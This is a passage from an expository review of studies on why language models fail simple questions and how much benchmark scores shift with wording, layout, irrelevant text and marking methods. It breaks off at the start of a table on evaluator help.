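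Reasoning models did better, but their scores still fluctuated. Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on newer versions of the problem that were less likely to be in the training data, including one about male and female friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8 percent on the friends version, although it scored 97.3 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A smaller Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94.3 percent on MATH-500 and 0.3 percent on the friends version. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 percent over three versions, and their scores fluctuated only weakly. The researchers could not rule out that these two models had seen similar problems in training.

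The researchers had reason to worry that the Alice problem had leaked into training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after they had published the problem. It solved the problem almost every time but did badly on an unpublished version with both an Alice and a Bob. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem, it went from almost no right answers to almost all right, but still did badly on the version with Alice and Bob. Leaked examples could therefore produce Claude's pattern of results, but the experiment doesn't show that they did, and a month is a short time for a new problem to reach a model's training data.

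Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that models fail to recognize that the versions have the same structure. This conclusion fits the results but comes close to restating them, and it doesn't explain why one pair of numbers is easy and another nearly impossible. The study also covers only one family of problems, which the researchers call a key limitation.

### Familiar text pulls the answer towards it

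In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted what errors language models would make based on how they are trained. The models learn autoregression, which means predicting each next word from the words before it. The researchers argued that a model trained this way on internet text should do better when the task is common in that text, when the right answer is a likely piece of text, and, to a lesser degree, when the input is a likely piece of text. They argued that this should hold even for tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

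Decoding a shift cipher means replacing each letter with the one a fixed number of places away in the alphabet, so the same procedure always gives the single right answer. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words.

A little probability theory shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is choosing between a common sentence and a rare one as the decoded message. The odds are

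$$\frac{P(\text{common}\mid\text{cipher})}{P(\text{rare}\mid\text{cipher})} = \frac{P(\text{cipher}\mid\text{common})}{P(\text{cipher}\mid\text{rare})}\times\frac{P(\text{common})}{P(\text{rare})}.$$

If the letters favour the rare sentence by ten to one, but the common sentence is 50 times as frequent in ordinary text, the common sentence comes out five times as likely. A program that decoded every letter perfectly would rule out the common sentence, however frequent it was. Familiarity therefore does the most harm when a model interprets the input unreliably.

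How common a task is can also affect whether a model gets it right. Shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet is a standard way to hide spoilers online, and it appears over 100 times as often in internet text as a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but decoded the same sentence from a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong result when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

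McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to make mistakes, so these error rates don't show how often the models err in everyday use. The evidence comes from comparisons within each task, most of which matched their predictions.

A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the tests with a preview version of OpenAI's o1 and found that training for reasoning had reduced the influence of familiar text but not removed it. Accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. The difference between common and rare tasks had largely disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking for lists in reverse alphabetical order in which every word began with "i". Forming acronyms from the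 second letter of each word instead of the first barely reduced o1's accuracy, but it took far more tokens.

Famous puzzles provide a more direct test, because a small edit can make a hard puzzle trivial while leaving it looking the same. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 puzzles this way. One describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some ingenuity. The edited version has 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so these can pair off and all turn maroon.

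Every model did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8 to 62.9 percent and GPT-4o from 75.3 to 19.6. In about a fifth of its answers, o1 reproduced the original puzzle's solution almost exactly and got the easy version wrong as a result.

The researchers then rewrote 64 of the easy versions, keeping the logic but changing the setting from chameleons to fans of three football clubs.

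| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version, familiar wording | Easy version, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better with the new wording, which is good evidence that resemblance to a famous puzzle lowers scores. The resemblance does not explain the whole loss, though, because the new wording recovered 19 of the 25 points GPT-4o had lost but only 9 of o1's 27. o3, the newest OpenAI model in the group, lost nothing on these 64 questions. Its five-point gain from the new wording amounts to three questions, which could be luck.

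More recent models still show the effect, at least when they answer without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) edited 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days later. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9 percent on the real riddles and 50.7 percent on the edited ones. The 100 human participants did better on the edited riddles, averaging 80.5 percent, compared with 50.5 percent on the real ones.

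Human participants mostly took the same questions literally, even though the ending "How is that possible?" suggests a trick and could make it reasonable to look for one. Of the models' errors on the edited riddles, 90.8 percent came from giving an inventive answer where a literal one was enough.

The study's best evidence comes from a memorization test, in which the researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models could reproduce up to 43 percent of the riddles nearly verbatim. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. The second effect was modest, with an odds ratio of 0.76 per unit of memorization, which would lower an even chance of success to about 43 percent. None of the nine models used a thinking mode. Malek and colleagues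 found smaller losses in models that did, so users of such modes would probably see a figure higher than the 50.7 percent.

Familiar text may also contribute to the car wash error. When people ask online whether to walk or drive to a place 50 metres away, the right answer is presumably to walk in most cases. A model trained on such exchanges would learn the strong preference for walking that the sweeps measured, so the first cause may partly be an instance of this one.

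### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

In the best-known study of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates. They generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers, tested 25 models, and reported that scores fell on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, which had little effect. Scores fell significantly for all models when the researchers added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as a remark that a few of the apples in a counting problem were small. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of understanding the mathematics.

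Many people cited the study as proof that language models cannot reason, but later work has weakened its finding about numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main experiment on 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight.

Their main complaint is about how to count the evidence. The 5,000 variants come from only 100 problems, and some of these are harder than others for a given model, so 50 variants of one problem do not amount to 50 independent tests. Długosz and colleagues gave every problem its own baseline difficulty and then estimated whether being a variant changed the odds of a right answer:

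$$\text{log-odds}(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{variant} + u_{\text{problem}}.$$

Here $u_{\text{problem}}$ is the difficulty of the underlying problem and $\beta_1$ is the effect of interest. Refitting the model 2,000 times on random resamples of the 100 problems gave an estimate of the uncertainty in $\beta_1$.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. Once they accounted for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. It disappeared in five of the eight under each of four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write a short program to do the calculation.

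The remaining models seemed to fail in different ways. Phi-2 still did worse on the variants when it had to calculate in words but not when it could write code, which suggests weak arithmetic. Gemma-2b improved when the worked examples in the prompt listed the given quantities under a heading, perhaps because it had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data. They present all of these explanations as hypotheses, and checking them would require examining the models' internals.

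The re-test used 100 problems, which makes a drop of a few points hard to detect, so a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. It also covered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. Długosz and colleagues also argue that a slip with large numbers should not count as a reasoning error. That distinction matters for the debate about whether models reason, but less for someone who needs the right total.

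Nezhurina and colleagues point out that strong models such as GPT-4o handled the GSM-Symbolic variants well, so that study did not show the kind of breakdown in strong models that they found with the Alice problem.

Długosz and colleagues left out the irrelevant clauses, so their criticism does not apply to that result. In 2025, Malek and colleagues found that distracting text also lowered reasoning models' scores. They generated arithmetic word problems, each including statements about four people irrelevant to the question, and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Adding sixty more irrelevant sentences lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 65 to 25 percent and o1's from 40 to 25 percent. Each score is based on only 20 problems, and the added sentences make a problem much longer as well as more distracting.

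A single irrelevant clause in a question may no longer affect models' answers much. Li and colleagues added one to the everyday scenarios in CORE-100, their benchmark of closely matched question pairs, and the answers of ten recent models hardly changed. However, the added clauses only described details such as the colour of a couch's cover, which are probably less misleading than an extra number in an arithmetic problem.

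### Models receive tokens, not letters

For a long time, many models gave the wrong number of r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that they never receive the letters. Before a model processes a prompt, software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. It might cut "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", so the model would receive two numbers instead of ten letters. To count the letters, the model must have learned from other text how each token is spelled.

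If this is right, models should find it much harder to count letters than words. Malek and colleagues asked seven models to count how often one word occurred in a short paragraph, and all got at least 95 percent right within five attempts. When asked to count a single character instead, six of the seven scored between 5 and 30 percent.

Tokens probably don't fully explain that gap. A common letter might occur 50 times in a 100-word paragraph, while most words occur once or twice. Someone who misses 1 percent of the letters will get a count of 50 wrong about 40 percent of the time. A fairer comparison would use letters and words that occur equally often.

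The seventh model, o1, counted characters correctly in every case. It also works on tokens, so tokens make counting letters difficult but not impossible. A reasoning model can write out the word one letter at a time and count the letters. OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought, so outsiders cannot check whether o1 did this.

Tokens also don't explain which wrong answer a model gives. In an example from *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string, then answered 30 for another that had 29. McCoy and colleagues note that 30 appears much more often in text than 29. Tokens may have made it hard for GPT-4 to get an exact count, and it may then have answered 30 because that number is more common.

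This cause explains fewer errors than people sometimes assume. The car wash question doesn't depend on spelling. In the Alice study, the control questions also contained small numbers of brothers and sisters, and models handled them without trouble.

### Which causes predict errors in advance?

With five causes to choose from, an evaluator can easily find one that fits an error after it has happened. A cause is more useful if the evaluator can use it to predict, before the test, which questions a model will get wrong.

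Familiarity has the best record of predicting which easy questions models get wrong. McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from how developers train models, and anyone can estimate how common a phrase or task is without running the model being tested. The predictions also held for o1, which OpenAI trained differently and released a year later. The riddle study allows predictions about single questions, because if a model can recite a riddle, an evaluator can expect it to do somewhat worse on an altered version.

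We can predict from tokenization that tasks that depend on spelling will cause trouble, but we can no longer assume that a strong model will fail them, since o1 got a perfect score.

The cue-and-constraint account predicts that errors become more frequent as the cue gets stronger, and in HOB they did so steadily for 12 of 14 models. The account can't predict which models will fail, because that depends on each model's initial bias toward walking, which researchers have to measure. Researchers also discovered that car wash questions are especially difficult, which the account had not predicted. This finding can now serve as a prediction, and when Li and colleagues went on to test ten models on CORE-100, the models again missed the constraint most often on questions of this type.

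The explanation of the Alice results describes errors after the fact. It gives us reason to expect models to do much worse on some versions of a simple problem than on others, and so to test several, but we have to run them to find out which ones. *GSM-Symbolic* has a similar limitation, except that larger numbers in a problem are a warning sign for some small models.

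## How much do wording and layout change a score?

Most published benchmark scores come from a single wording of each question. To measure how much a score depends on that wording, an evaluator can ask each question in several ways. The edits must be meaning-preserving changes, which keep the correct answer the same, such as a typo, a paraphrase or a new layout. New numbers in an arithmetic problem, like those in *GSM-Symbolic*, don't count because they change the answer.

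Suppose a model answers five questions, each worded five ways. In this table, 1 means a right answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Wording E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Question 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Question 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
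| Score | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 48% |

From these 25 answers an evaluator could report at least five different scores.

| Score | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Right answers among all 25 | 48% |
| Best wording | Right answers under the single wording that does best | 60% |
| Worst wording | Right answers under the single wording that does worst | 40% |
| Any wording | Questions the model gets right in at least one wording | 80% |
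| All wordings | Questions the model gets right in every wording | 20% |

The average estimates the score people get when they don't choose their wording carefully. The all-wording score matters more to a company whose customers will phrase the same request in many different ways. The any-wording score comes closest to measuring capability, but a user could match it only by knowing in advance which wording works for each question.

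The any-wording score rises as the evaluator adds wordings, even if the model is guessing. A model that guesses at random among four options on each wording will get about 97 percent of questions right in at least one of twelve wordings. Adding wordings also lowers the all-wording score. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of being right on each wording will get only about 54 percent of questions right in all twelve. Neither score means much unless the evaluator also reports the number of wordings.

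The model scores 60 percent under both wording A and wording D, but it gets question 4 right only under A and question 3 right only under D. An evaluator who switched from A to D would see the same score, although two of the five answers had changed.

A standard piece of statistics separates the effect of the questions from the effect of the wordings. Let $Y$ be the mark, 1 or 0, of an answer drawn at random from the table. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings in which the model gets question $i$ right, and $\bar p$ the overall average. With $n$ questions, the variance of $Y$ splits into two parts:

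$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{V_{\text{item}}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{V_{\text{prompt}}}.$$

The item part is large when the model finds some questions much easier than others. The prompt part is large when the model's answers to the same question vary with the wording. In the table, the total variance is $0.48 \times 0.52 = 0.2496$. Questions 1 and 5 add nothing to the prompt part, because wording never changes the result. Questions 2, 3 and 4 contribute 0.16, 0.24 and 0.16, so the prompt part, averaged over all five questions, is 0.112. The item part is the remaining 0.1376. Wording therefore accounts for $0.112 / 0.2496$, or 45 percent, of the variance.

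This percentage is easy to misread because it also depends on how the model does on questions where wording makes no difference. Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly in four wordings out of five, and another 90 correctly in every wording. Wording accounts for 82 percent of its variance. If the model instead got 45 of those 90 right in every wording and the other 45 wrong in every wording, the figure would be 6 percent, although its answers to the first ten questions would be just as unstable. A high percentage can therefore mean that a model's answers often change, or only that the model gets nearly everything else right.

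### From single layouts to Brittlebench

Later papers on this subject usually cite two studies from 2024. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues varied capital letters, spaces, separators and other features of prompt layout across many tasks. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, summarize the result as a shift in accuracy of up to 76 percent. Because that figure is a maximum, it is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary layout change. Mizrahi and colleagues, in *State of What Art?*, found significant differences in accuracy between prompts and argued that evaluators should use a range of prompts instead of one.

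Most of the early work tested small open models, and many people assumed that larger ones would grow out of the problem. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, revised in October 2026, put that assumption to the test. They made 15 kinds of edit to the questions in public benchmarks and sorted the edits into four groups:

- Word-level edits add typos, drop common words such as "of", merge or split words, or insert extra spaces.
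- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question, in three different ways.

The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks, ranging from general knowledge (MMLU) to graduate-level science (GPQA). The table gives the clean score for five of the eight models and the points each lost to the most harmful edit in each group. The last column is an unweighted average over all 15 edits, calculated from the detailed results.

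| Model | Clean score | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Reported average drop | Average over all 15 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
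| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |

The "average drop" that Romanou and colleagues report is an average of four worst cases. One of the 15 edits chosen at random would usually lower a model's score by less. The difference is greatest for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 11.5 points on their measure but 4.7 on the plain average, not much more than GPT-5 lost. Most of Llama's loss came from two edits, putting quotation marks around the text and adding a persona. Paraphrasing slightly raised its score.

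Word-level edits lowered the scores of every model, including the large commercial ones. But the edits were harsh. At the default setting, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, so about half the words in a typical question were misspelled. Three experts and an AI judge checked whether the edits removed anything needed to answer, and the judge found a problem in only five of 2,400 cases. This shows that the correct answers stayed the same, but a careful person might still find the edited questions harder. The drops are measured against each model's score on the original questions, not against how people do on the edited ones.

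The size of the drops also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled their six benchmarks, the 95 percent interval for GPT-5's drop from word-level changes ran from 4 to 17 points. Some small score changes may not reflect harm. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gained 1.5 points when the text had extra spaces at both ends.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance as in the worked example. Wording accounted for more than 25 percent of the variance for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. If a model is right 80 percent of the time and wording accounts for half the variance, two edits picked at random would give different results on about one question in six. A model's average score can therefore fall by only two or three points even though many of its answers change.

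On MMLU and GPQA, wording accounted for more than half the variance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached a similar level on these benchmarks, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. This is plausible near the top of the scale, as the 82 percent example shows. But GPQA is hard, and a model that is close to guessing on a question will also change its answer when the wording changes slightly. A large share of variance from wording can therefore mean either that a model is near the top of the scale or that it is close to guessing.

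The edits also affected comparisons between models. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models on a benchmark in 63 percent of cases, including those where two neighbours with nearly equal scores swapped places. Rank correlation measures the size of these changes. With six models, one swap of neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.94. Extra spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, roughly one or two such swaps. Typos gave 0.82, quotation marks 0.67 and line breaks 0.63, enough to make a ranking of similar models unreliable.

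The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with two edits applied in a row. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to 45 percent, far more than either edit alone, and the order of the edits could change the result.

The study also tested two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on programming tasks (HumanEval) and school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). Word-level edits lowered Llama's programming score from 47.6 to 1.8 percent. The models had copied the damage into their code, splitting names such as "number" in two, so the program would not run. That is a real failure, but few readers would call an edit that breaks up the names in a program harmless. On the arithmetic problems, adding a persona or similar text raised Llama's score by 12 points and lowered Qwen's by 11.

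These results have two main limits. GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking and had a lower clean score than Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, so its figures are a poor guide to how it performs with more thinking. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so any random variation between runs counts as brittleness. For example, GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly in seven of Opper's ten identical calls. If its true rate was 70 percent, that question would add $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ to the sum behind $V_{\text{prompt}}$ even if the wording never changed. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their estimate as an upper bound. They set the temperature to zero for Claude Opus 4.5, which should remove most of the random variation.

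### Separating wording from chance

Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) controlled for randomness in *On the Brittleness of LLMs* by having every model always choose the most likely next token, so if the answer changes after an edit, the edit caused it.

The researchers chose the simplest task they could think of, deciding whether a short list contains a given element. One question was whether the set of hearts, diamonds, clubs and spades contains "North". They wrote 22 sets of four words or numbers, listed each set in every possible order, and put the questions into 2,880 templates. A third of the templates were in plain English and the rest were in Python code. Seven open models answered more than 60 million prompts in total.

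The models answered 98.6 percent of the questions correctly on average, ranging from 94.7 percent for Llama 3.2 3B to 99.9 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. These would be excellent scores on a normal benchmark, but the models still gave more than three-quarters of a million wrong answers, all to questions that a young child could answer by looking.

Changing the order of a set's elements was enough to produce an error. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered that the set of hearts, clubs and spades does not contain "East", but got it wrong when the suits were listed as hearts, spades, clubs. For some questions, only particular orders caused errors. A test that used one order per set would have missed most of these cases, and the share of questions with at least one order that caused an error was much higher than the overall error rate.

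No wording was best for every model. Some models did better when the prompt gave the set first, others when it gave the element first. Of the 480 templates that posed the question in one English sentence, none gave perfect results on all seven models, and many were perfect for only one. Errors overlapped little between models, except for the two largest Llamas. An evaluator who tunes a prompt on one model and uses it to test others may give the first model an advantage.

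The meaning of the words also affected the results, although it should be irrelevant to whether a list contains a word. Most of the models were more likely to report a missing word as present when it was related to the words in the list. Llama 3.1 8B made this error 1.5 percent of the time when the missing word belonged to the same category as the others, such as "hearts" in a list of the other three suits, and 0.6 percent of the time when it did not. This resembles the effect of familiar text described earlier, since "hearts" usually appears alongside the other suits.

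The researchers required a one-word answer, so the models could not work through the list in writing first. They also tested only open models from 2024 and early 2025. The study is good evidence that harmless changes can cause errors, but weaker evidence about how often current products make such errors.

A study of programming problems shows what can go wrong when researchers do not separate the effect of wording from chance. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) gave GPT-4o 1,191 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. They kept the 750 it solved, replaced a keyword in each with a synonym, and asked again. GPT-4o solved 93 percent with one word replaced, 90.9 percent with two, and 90.7 percent with three.

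Part of the fall from 100 percent to 93 would probably have happened without changing a word. The starting score was 100 percent only because the researchers had removed every problem GPT-4o failed. Some of the remaining 750 will have been lucky successes, and GPT-4o would have missed a few of them on a second attempt at the original wording. The pattern of scores fits this explanation. Replacing one word lowered the score by seven points, and replacing two more lowered it by only another two. If the synonyms were causing most of the drop, one would expect the second and third to lower the score by more than that. The study didn't retest GPT-4o on the unchanged problems, which would have shown how much of the drop the synonyms caused. The synonym results are therefore weak evidence for its conclusion that GPT-4o relies on memory instead of reasoning.

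### Answers that change under a steady average

Zhang and colleagues made the comparison with chance part of their design. They left each question unchanged and put irrelevant text in front of it, by default about 10,000 tokens of made-up words like those from a random generator. Like a change of wording, the added text does not change the correct answer. Irrelevant text is also common in practice, because a model that works through files or web pages will have plenty of it in its prompt.

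They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Every question got 20 attempts without the extra text and 20 with it. The change for question $i$, written $\Delta_i$, is its success rate with the text minus its success rate without. The average of $\Delta_i$ gives the ordinary change in the score, where gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues added two other measures. Instability is the average size of the change regardless of direction:

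$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

The other measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss on the tenth of questions that suffered most.

Chance inflates both measures. If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a question whatever the prompt, its success rates in two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. The researchers estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing both "before" and "after" results from the attempts without extra text, then subtracted it. These are the corrected results for five of the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

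| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in score | Instability | Loss on the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The nonsense moved Grok's average score by only a tenth of a point, but that average hides larger changes on individual questions. Grok's success rate fell by 21 points on the worst-hit tenth of questions, and gains elsewhere made up for the loss. Across the models, most questions were stable, and the most improved tenth and the most damaged tenth accounted for 88 percent of all the change.

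Each model had its own set of unstable questions. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between different models' changes was 0.00 on average. Noisy measurements don't explain this, because the correlation averaged 0.73 when Zhang and colleagues split one model's attempts in half and compared the halves. An evaluator can't find the unstable questions by looking for badly written ones, since a question's ambiguity had no relation to how much the results changed. A model's uncertainty was a little more useful. If a model sometimes got a question right and sometimes wrong without the extra text, its results on that question were somewhat more likely to change when the researchers added the text, for better or worse.

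Just ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect. Real web pages and a history of other questions and answers, which are closer to real use, also had one. The main limitation is that the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. For GPT-5.4, even a low level of reasoning removed much of the instability, though some questions were still badly affected.

The effects of rewording can cancel out in the same way. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for editing benchmark questions, reports that swapping in easily confused words changed about fifty answers on each model tested but left accuracy almost unchanged. This is a preview of a larger study, and running the unedited questions again would show how many of the fifty change without any edit.

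Accuracy also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano each changed about 19.5 percent of their answers under the same kind of edit. Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 8, because more of Qwen's changes were between wrong answers. Choosing a prompt for its accuracy also doesn't guarantee stable answers. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested many prompts for sorting medical records with Llama 3 70B and found that prompts of similar accuracy differed widely in how often a paraphrase changed the result.

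### Unstable answers or strict marking?

A model's score can change even when its answer doesn't, because the marking may fail to recognize a correct answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such marking errors explain much of the sensitivity earlier researchers measured.

Two common ways of marking have drawn criticism. In one, software searches the reply for an answer in a fixed format and marks anything else wrong. A model that writes "Fifty years" where the key has "50 years" may lose half the credit. In the other, the software compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, such as "A" and "B", and takes the most probable as the model's choice, without reading a reply. If a new layout leads the model to begin its reply differently, those probabilities may be a poor guide to what it would have answered.

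Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the layout of the options. They scored the answers in the traditional way where they could, then scored them again by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer meant the same as the key.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored anywhere from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template when software compared option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the average score was 90 percent and the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of the four open models were also more consistent with the judge, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

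Two further results support their argument. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the traditional marking software can recognize different ways of writing the same expression, and its scores were as stable as the judge's. Older models were also steadier than they had seemed, so the improvement does not come only from newer models. When the judge replaced the marking software, Llama 2 7B's standard deviation across templates fell from 14 points to 2, and its average score rose from 37 to 56 percent.

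This is strong evidence that many early reports exaggerated the problem, at least for average scores and rankings, but weaker evidence that individual answers are stable. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. They report that correctness was the same under every template for 73 percent of the questions, which they present as a high figure. For the other 27 percent, at least one template gave a different result. On GPQA, that share was 48 percent.

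These human marks can be compared with Brittlebench. Hua and colleagues measured agreement between templates with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all templates give the same result on every question and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. For right-or-wrong marks under $k$ templates, kappa ($\kappa$) converts directly into wording's share of the variance:

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\kappa).$$

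| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates | Kappa | Wording's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 0.77 | 22% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80% | 0.73 | 25% |
| GPQA | Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 0.67 | 30% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 0.73 | 25% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% | 0.79 | 20% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% | 0.79 | 19% |

So even when people do the marking, wording accounts for a fifth to nearly a third of the variance. The NarrativeQA figure is probably too high, because the human markers often disagreed on that benchmark. These shares are close to Brittlebench's figure for commercial models and well below the half it reports for most open models. The gap may come partly from Brittlebench's strict marking and partly from the edits, because Hua and colleagues changed instructions and layout but didn't add typos. Where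 the two studies made similar changes, their results broadly agree. Paraphrasing lowered most Brittlebench models' scores by less than a point, although GPT-5's fell by nearly six.

Strict marking probably explains Brittlebench's most dramatic results. Its software accepted an answer only inside a particular tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 percent when the prompt included worked examples and quotation marks surrounded the text. Guessing would have scored about 20 percent or more, so the software must have found no readable answer in many of the model's replies. Strict marking may also explain why padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the arithmetic problems from 65 to 20 percent. Even 65 percent looks suspiciously low for a model that averaged 81.5 percent on benchmarks that included graduate-level science.

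A separate analysis by Romanou and colleagues partly tests whether unreadable answers explain Claude Opus 4.5's losses. It covers typos, dropped words and extra spaces, and leaves out every question for which they couldn't extract an answer. Claude lost 2.8 points in this analysis, compared with 4.3 to 6.5 for the same three edits in the main results. Unreadable answers may account for part of the difference, but the two analyses also weight the benchmarks differently. Unreadable answers can't explain the remaining 2.8-point loss.

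Strict marking explains even less of the other results. In the set-membership study, only 0.14 percent of answers were unclear, and these made up about a tenth of the answers marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues had a model grade every response by its meaning and still found large changes on individual questions. Jo and colleagues ran each program against test cases, so chance is a problem for their results, but answer format is not.

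Nobody appears to have regraded the 2024 results of Sclar and colleagues with a judge, so it is unclear how much of the 76 percent would remain. The Llama 2 result suggests that much of it might disappear.

Whether an unreadable answer should count as an error depends on what the score is for. If another program has to read the model's output, a reply in the wrong format is as useless as a wrong answer, and a model that loses the format whenever someone adds quotation marks is unreliable. But the same score does not show that the quotation marks made the model worse at science.

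## How much does help change the result?

When a model fails a question, an evaluator can test it again with help. This help ranges from a second attempt at the same prompt, which gives the model no new information, to a leading question, which nearly gives the answer away. The more of the answer the evaluator supplies, the less a right answer shows about what the model could do alone. The table lists seven kinds of help, from those that supply the least of the answer to those that supply the most.

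| Help | What the evaluator adds | What a right answer then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Another attempt | Nothing | The model can reach the answer unaided, unless it guessed |
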